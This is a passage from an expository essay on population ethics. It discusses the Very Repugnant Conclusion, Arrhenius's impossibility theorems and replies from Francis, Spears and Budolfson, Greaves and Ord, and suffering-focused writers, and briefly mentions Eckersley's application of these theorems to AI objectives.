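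Carlson grants that his two-number theory is too simple and suggests that an excellent life may instead require a combination of goods, perhaps pleasure, knowledge, friendship and freedom. A life with only mild pleasure gets slightly better with every extra second, but on this view it never becomes excellent without another kind of good, and adding one may not be a small step.

Francis replies with a series of lives that starts with any excellent life. Each step makes one second of the life slightly more painful or extends the life by one second. Each change seems to make only a small difference, but enough of them produce a very long life of agony, which is worse than any ordinary life. So small steps seem to connect very different levels of welfare. Carlson had suggested in a 2022 paper that a little more pain might cross a threshold and cause a sharp drop in welfare. Francis considers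 one way this could happen, where the pain destroys a good such as friendship, but he thinks such goods fade gradually. If agony makes friendship impossible to enjoy, slightly less agony makes it nearly impossible.

A defender of Carlson's view can insist that one of these steps is large even though they all look small. The defender must then accept that, somewhere in the series, a second of slightly worse pain takes away more than any amount of mild pleasure could make up for. This is hard to believe about any particular second. But it is also hard to believe that removing any particular grain of sand stops a heap from being a heap, even though removing enough grains does. According to an abstract on PhilArchive, Thomas argued in his 2016 Oxford thesis that some of the impossibility theorems have little more force than this ancient puzzle.

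Risk is a more serious problem for the escape. Even if welfare has large gaps, probabilities can change in small steps. Suppose one person faces a one-in-a-billion chance of dropping from (5, 0) to (0, 1), and accepting this risk would increase the inferior welfare of a trillion people. If Carlson's ranking uses expected totals, the tiny chance outweighs the trillion gains. According to a notice from the OOC doctoral training partnership, Elliott Thornley argued in 2021 that every ranking of risky prospects has at least one counterintuitive implication, and that denying small steps does not help.

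### Is it worse than the Repugnant Conclusion?

Most people find the Very Repugnant Conclusion harder to accept than Parfit's. Francis argues that the extra difficulty has nothing to do with comparing populations of different sizes. Suppose 103 billion people each have a welfare of 1. If a billion of them drop to −100 and the other 102 billion rise to 2, total welfare goes up by a billion. General Non-Elitism and General Non-Extreme Priority also favour some trade of this kind, provided enough people gain. So if the original population, whose lives are all barely worth living, is better than a million excellent lives, the population with a billion terrible lives is better still.

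Francis proves that, given such trade-offs, a view that avoids the Very Repugnant Conclusion must also avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. He calls this general result the Very Repugnant Proposition. The philosophers Arrhenius had in mind, who accept the Repugnant Conclusion but not the Very Repugnant Conclusion, must therefore reject one of the trade-off conditions or deny that small steps always connect welfare levels.

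This does not show that the two conclusions are equally easy to accept. Someone might reject the Very Repugnant Conclusion because they think it is wrong for a billion people to suffer terribly so that others gain almost nothing. The proposition shows that this person must also object to the same trade when the population is fixed, which seems natural.

### Francis's Additive Impossibility Result

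Anyone who rejects mere addition has reason to doubt Weak Non-Sadism, because it compares additions to an existing population. Francis's main theorem, the Additive Impossibility Result, replaces it with the condition that some population of terrible lives, taken on its own, is worse than every population of good lives. This condition is much harder to deny. The average view and Ng's view satisfy it, but the critical-level view does not, because that view implies the Strong Sadistic Conclusion.

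In return, Francis needs a stronger condition against repugnant conclusions. It requires that there be an excellent population and an amount of suffering such that, whoever else exists, adding the excellent lives is better than adding at least that much suffering along with any number of lives barely worth living. He proves that no ranking satisfies both conditions as well as the two trade-off conditions, assuming that small steps connect all welfare levels and that "worse than" is never circular.

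The proof constructs such a circle. In a huge population of lives barely worth living, two groups drop into terrible lives so that everyone else can gain slightly. This is better if enough people gain. Next, excellent lives replace one of the terrible groups and all the barely good lives, which is also better under the ban on repugnance. The excellent people then drop into bad lives so that the much larger group still suffering can suffer slightly less, which is another improvement under General Non-Elitism. But everyone now has a bad life, so the original population, in which every life was good, is better.

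The average view breaks the circle by violating the ban on repugnance. If a billion people already live at −100, adding a million people at 100 raises the average only to about −99.8. Adding a thousand people at −100 and 100 billion at 1 raises it to about 0. So the average view favours the repugnant addition, although it would never rank that group above the excellent one if nobody else existed.

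Francis argues that this is still repugnant. The existence of aliens in an unreachable part of the universe shouldn't affect whether an excellent future for humanity is better than a drab but much larger one. This is persuasive, but defenders of the average view have already accepted that people elsewhere can affect such comparisons.

Some philosophers, including Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels, would accept the circle and conclude that "better than" is not transitive. Francis objects that someone whose preferences run in a circle could pay a little for each exchange and end up with what they started with. Arrhenius instead replies that he can restate his theorems in terms of what a person ought to choose, without assuming transitivity. The result is a situation in which every available choice is wrong.

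Francis rejects the condition that rules out repugnant conclusions and accepts a version of the Very Repugnant Conclusion. He does so because he thinks a large enough population of barely good lives contains more of what makes life worth living, and because he sees no good explanation of how the other conditions could be false. He expects few people to agree.

### Giving suffering priority

People who give priority to suffering instead reject General Non-Extreme Priority. The philosopher Simon Knutsson considers it immoral to increase some people's positive welfare at the expense of someone else's negative welfare, and says a satisfactory theory should not favour doing so. He therefore regards all of Arrhenius's impossibility theorems as "non-issues" for views like his. His position is consistent, since the proofs of the 2003 and 2011 theorems both offset terrible lives by raising other people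 to excellent ones.

How hard this answer is to accept depends on which suffering gets priority. If all suffering does, one person's drop from −1 to −2 is worse than leaving a trillion people at 1 when they could have been at 100. The view that only terrible suffering has this priority is easier to believe, but it requires a line between terrible suffering and the rest. If the line is at −50 and priority is absolute, one person's drop from −50 to −51 is worse than any number of people dropping from 100 to −50.

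## How later writers have used the two conclusions

### Adding a background population

The Very Repugnant Conclusion is a reason to prefer another view to the total view only if that other view avoids it. The average view avoids it on Arrhenius's definition, which compares two populations when nobody else exists. The economist Dean Spears and the philosopher Mark Budolfson consider that restriction arbitrary, because every real choice leaves some lives unaffected, including those of everyone who has already died. In *Repugnant conclusions* (2021), they therefore add a background population of unaffected lives to the definition. On their version, a view implies the Very Repugnant Conclusion if, for any excellent population and any number of terrible lives, there is some background population to which, according to the view, it is better to add the terrible lives and enough lives barely worth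 living than to add the excellent population.

The average view implies this version, as the earlier example with a billion people already living at −100 shows. It also does so when the background people are not suffering. If a million people live at 0.5, adding ten at 100 raises the average to about 0.501, while adding ten at −100 and a million at 1 raises it to about 0.75.

The total view gives the same verdicts here, but in other cases only the average view does. In one of Spears and Budolfson's examples, ten people live at −10, and the choice is between adding ten people at 9 and adding 10,000 people at one millionth. Adding the ten is better on the total view, but adding the 10,000 is better on the average view, because it raises the average to about −0.01 rather than −0.5.

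Their theorem covers rankings that are transitive, include every pair of populations and treat everyone alike. It needs two further assumptions:

- **Aggregation.** As more and more people share one welfare level, the whole population becomes about as good as one of the same size with everyone at that level, whatever happens to a fixed group of others.
- **A link between welfare and value.** Either a larger, better-off population is better than a smaller one when both are perfectly equal and have positive welfare, or any equal population with positive welfare is better than any equal population with negative welfare.

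The proof starts with a background population slightly worse off than the people whose lives are barely worth living. If this population is large enough, adding the excellent lives makes almost no difference, so the outcome is about as good as one with everyone at the background level. The proof then adds the terrible lives to the same background, along with enough lives barely worth living to far outnumber everyone else. That outcome is about as good as one with everyone at the barely good level, which is higher than the background level. The theorem covers the total view, the average view, Ng's view and versions of each that give extra weight to the worse off.

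Critical-level views escape the Very Repugnant Conclusion because they violate both forms of the second assumption. Spears and Budolfson use a broader definition that covers these views, the extended very repugnant conclusion, in which the tiny benefits may go to people who exist anyway. With a critical level of 10, adding ten people at 100 raises the score by 900. Adding ten people at −100 lowers it by 1,100, but if 3,000 existing people also gain 1 each, the net change is a rise of 1,900, which is more than 900.

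Even maximin implies the extended version. If the worst-off person is at −200, then under maximin it is better to raise that person to −199 and add ten people at −100 than to add ten excellent lives. This is harsh, but the benefit goes to someone in agony, so it is hard to see this as the same fault as creating agony to make comfortable people slightly more comfortable.

### Can the test still choose between views?

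Spears and Budolfson argue that if implying the original conclusion disqualifies a view, then implying it with a background population should too, since the existence of people in the distant past does not make the choice less repugnant. No plausible view would meet that standard. They conclude that neither version disqualifies a view, and that a test every plausible view fails cannot help us choose among those views.

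One reply is that the definition without background people still distinguishes between the views, and that defenders of the average view have a reason to prefer that definition because they already let the background matter. Spears and Budolfson grant that the two definitions are logically equivalent only if unaffected people make no difference to a comparison. They think the dead are plainly irrelevant, which is a strong point against the average view, since it implies that the welfare of people in ancient Egypt can affect whether it is good to add people now. But this is an objection to the average view's dependence on the background, and it does not rely on the repugnant conclusion.

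It also matters which population is chosen first. Spears and Budolfson fix the excellent population, then look for a background that makes adding it the worse option. Arrhenius's Weak Quality Addition condition fixes the background first and requires that adding some excellent population be the better option. With a background of 1,000 people at −100, adding 1,021 people at 100 raises the average above 1, which no number of people at 1 can do. The average view therefore satisfies Arrhenius's condition, while the total view violates it for every background. So a test with a background population can still distinguish between views.

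Arrhenius also knew that background populations cause problems. According to Spears and Budolfson, Bill Anglin showed in 1977 that the average view implies the plain Repugnant Conclusion in this form, and Arrhenius's unpublished book extends the result to Ng's view. Spears and Budolfson add the terrible lives, a much wider class of views and the argument for dropping the test.

### The statement of 2021

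Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues (2021), in *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?*, take a similar position on Parfit's original conclusion. The 29 signatories of this statement, which appeared in the journal *Utilitas*, include Spears, Budolfson, Hilary Greaves, William MacAskill, Toby Ord and Nick Beckstead. Tännsjö, who accepts the Repugnant Conclusion, signed it, and so did Ng, who had designed a view to avoid it. Arrhenius is not among them. They agree on three claims:

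- The fact that a view implies the Repugnant Conclusion is not enough to show that the view is inadequate.
- The fact that many plausible principles imply it is no reason to doubt that ethics exists or is coherent.
- Other properties of a view matter too, and may prove decisive.

The signatories do not endorse the Repugnant Conclusion or total utilitarianism. They take no position on population policy, or on whether avoiding the conclusion counts in a view's favour. Their reasons differ. Some distrust intuitions about enormous numbers, and some read the impossibility theorems as arguments for the conclusion. Others doubt that "a life worth living" has a clear enough meaning for the conclusion to be a useful test.

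The statement mentions neither the Very Repugnant Conclusion nor the Sadistic Conclusion. A signatory could still reject any view that implies either of them, which is all that Arrhenius's theorems of 2003 and 2011 require. But Francis's Very Repugnant Proposition makes this position harder to hold.

Arrhenius has worked with the two critics on a more practical question. In *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics?*, Arrhenius, Budolfson and Spears (2020) suggest that every population axiology may recommend the same climate policy. In *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology or for Public Policy?*, Budolfson and Spears (2022) explain how this could happen. If the total and average views both recommend larger emission cuts than politics allows, both favour cutting as fast as politics allows.

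They argue that the two views can also agree about population size if future people are better off than past people. Suppose 100 billion people have lived at an average of 10. Adding 10 billion at 50 raises the overall average to about 13.6, while adding 100 billion at 40 raises it to 25. The average view then favours the larger future, even though everyone in it is worse off than the people in the smaller one.

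### Uncertainty about which view is right

Longtermists, who give great moral weight to the distant future, cannot always rely on such agreement. MacAskill writes in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), as quoted by Crooked Timber (2023), that population ethics "greatly affects how we should evaluate the end of civilisation". If adding a good life makes the world better, extinction could prevent an enormous amount of value.

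In *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*, Greaves and Ord (2017) start from the impossibility theorems. They describe the Sadistic Conclusion, without naming it, as one of the drawbacks of avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion, and infer that an honest inquirer should be uncertain which view is right. They then treat this uncertainty like uncertainty about facts, taking an option's value to be the average of its values on the different views, weighted by the person's credence (degree of belief) in each view.

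As the number of possible future people grows, the stakes on the total view grow without limit, while on most rival views they do not. The total view can therefore determine what someone should do even if they think it is probably false. In one example, humanity is expected to last another million years, with seven billion new people each century. Everyone alive now could give up 0.1% of their lifetime welfare to reduce the risk of imminent extinction by one in 100,000. On the total view, the expected gain equals 700 million whole lives and the loss equals seven million. If the only rival view counts just the people who already exist, a credence of slightly over 1% in the total view is enough to favour the sacrifice.

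This result depends on how one compares units of value across views. Greaves and Ord assume here that both views give the same value to a change in an existing person's welfare, and they say that other methods of comparison may give different answers. The result also depends on future lives being good enough. Credence in several critical-level views works like credence in a single view whose critical level is the weighted average of theirs. If the welfare of future lives is below that average, the same reasoning favours a smaller population.

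Greaves and Ord acknowledge that their method brings back a version of the Repugnant Conclusion, in which lives just above the averaged critical level replace lives barely worth living. The same reasoning also brings back the Very Repugnant Conclusion. Suppose someone has 1% credence in the total view and 99% in the average view, and treats a point of average welfare on the average view as equal to a point of total welfare on the total view. In the earlier choice between a million people at 100 and a billion at −100 together with a huge number at 1, this person would favour the second option with only about 10,000 more people at 1 than the total view requires. The number depends on how the two views' scales are compared, but some number is always enough.

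Greaves and Ord consider whether such results refute the method. They compare the extinction case to buying insurance against an unlikely fire, but think the repugnant case may be more like handing a wallet to a stranger who promises a vast reward by magic. They would therefore look for a repair that affects only cases combining tiny credences with enormous stakes.

In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019), Peter Eckersley, then at the Partnership on AI, applies Arrhenius's 2000 theorem to AI systems that make high-stakes decisions about people's lives, such as medical decision support and autonomous weapons. He argues that these systems should not have an objective that ranks every pair of outcomes, because any such objective must violate a strong ethical intuition, even if the system learns it from human feedback. He proposes objectives that preserve uncertainty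 by leaving some comparisons open or attaching probabilities to them. He proves that if the comparisons form a circle, at least two must stay open, since transitivity would settle a single open one. In his informal version of the Sadistic Conclusion, the better addition is a small number of "horribly tortured people", which is much stronger than Arrhenius's definition requires. Leaving comparisons open also does not avoid Arrhenius's later theorems, which cover incomplete rankings too. Eckersley says the largest difficulty is knowing how a system should act when the comparison it needs is open.

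### A positive critical level

In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill draws on Greaves and Ord's method and arrives at a low but positive critical level. Hyde (2023) complains that the book's only reason for accepting the Repugnant Conclusion is that the premises leading to it are nearly indisputable. A low critical level combines the difficulties that Arrhenius found in the total view and in critical-level views.

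Any positive critical level implies the Sadistic Conclusion. If the level is 1, a population with a billion people at −100 and just over 101.1 billion at 2 also scores higher than a million people at 100. If a life at 2 is barely worth living, this is effectively the Very Repugnant Conclusion.

### Whether happiness can offset suffering

Magnus Vinding (2022), in *Critique of MacAskill's "Is It Good to Make Happy People?"*, reports that MacAskill considers the Very Repugnant Conclusion the strongest objection to his favoured view. Vinding complains that MacAskill nevertheless discusses only the plain Repugnant Conclusion at length in his chapter on population ethics, and never asks whether happy lives can outweigh miserable ones. Vinding thinks this question matters more in practice. A very large civilisation might contain trillions of beings in constant agony even if they were a tiny minority,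 and on the total view that future would still be good if the rest were happy enough.

Vinding is one of the suffering-focused writers, who give special priority to reducing suffering. Others have drawn more modest lessons from the Very Repugnant Conclusion. Stuart Armstrong introduced it to readers of the online forum LessWrong in *The Very Repugnant Conclusion* (2019), with the advice to "enrich your moral theory rather than twisting your moral judgements". One reader suggested giving each additional person less weight, much as Ng's view does.

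The names of the two conclusions can cause confusion. *Reducing existential risks or wild animal suffering?*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, objects to what it calls the "sadistic repugnant conclusion", in which existing people become as miserable as possible while a huge number of new people have lives barely worth living. This is a form of the Very Repugnant Conclusion. To avoid it, the post recommends a critical level, which leads to the Sadistic Conclusion in Arrhenius's sense.

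Rejecting the Very Repugnant Conclusion does not commit someone to Vinding's stronger suggestion that happiness may be unable to outweigh extreme suffering at all. Someone can deny that lives barely worth living make up for agony and still believe that flourishing lives do. The surveys Vinding cites fit this intermediate position better. In a study by Lucius Caviola and colleagues, participants on average required at least three happy people for every unhappy one before a population was better than none. In a pilot study that asked 172 people about creating a new world, the median answer was 100 to one. Both figures show a strong asymmetry, but they are finite, so most of these participants did allow happy lives to offset unhappy ones. However, these questions were about people who generally suffer, and extreme suffering may be different. In a survey of 99 people, about 45% would not accept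 even one minute of extreme suffering for any amount of happiness.

A view on which only suffering counts avoids the Very Repugnant Conclusion, because no number of good lives can make up for a terrible one. But if the view adds up suffering across people, it has a similar implication. It counts adding ten people who each suffer 1,000 units as an improvement if this spares two million existing people 0.01 units of suffering each. Suffering-focused writers can answer that these small benefits at least relieve someone's suffering. The total view accepts this trade too, but it also accepts adding the ten people so that two million already blissful people can gain 0.01 units each. Vinding calls a case of this kind "Creating hell to please the blissful" and considers it an even stronger counterexample than the Very Repugnant Conclusion.

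The total view also allows the lives barely worth living to be full of agony. A life with a welfare of 1 might be quiet and painless, or might contain 1,000 units of agony and 1,001 of bliss. On the total view, it makes no difference which kind the enormous population has.

Counting only suffering also has a repugnant consequence. If a billion people have blissful lives except for one small pain of 0.01 each, their suffering adds up to ten million. The suffering of a thousand people in hell, at 1,000 each, adds up to only one million, so the hell ranks above the near-perfect paradise. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2023) includes a reply to this objection. Giving extreme suffering absolute priority over mild pain would avoid the result, but it would require a threshold somewhere between them.

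Defenders of the total view answer mainly by questioning the intuition. Huemer (2008), in *In Defence of Repugnance*, argues that opposition to the plain Repugnant Conclusion rests on a bare intuition that several factors may distort, while four separate arguments support the conclusion. The distortions that Zuber and colleagues list include the difficulty of grasping very large numbers and of seeing how a large number of small benefits adds up. Both could also affect judgements about the Very Repugnant Conclusion, since few people can picture what 100 billion slightly good lives are worth. But this answer works less well against someone who objects to the suffering itself, because that person may understand that the benefits add up to an enormous sum and still deny that it justifies a billion lives of agony.
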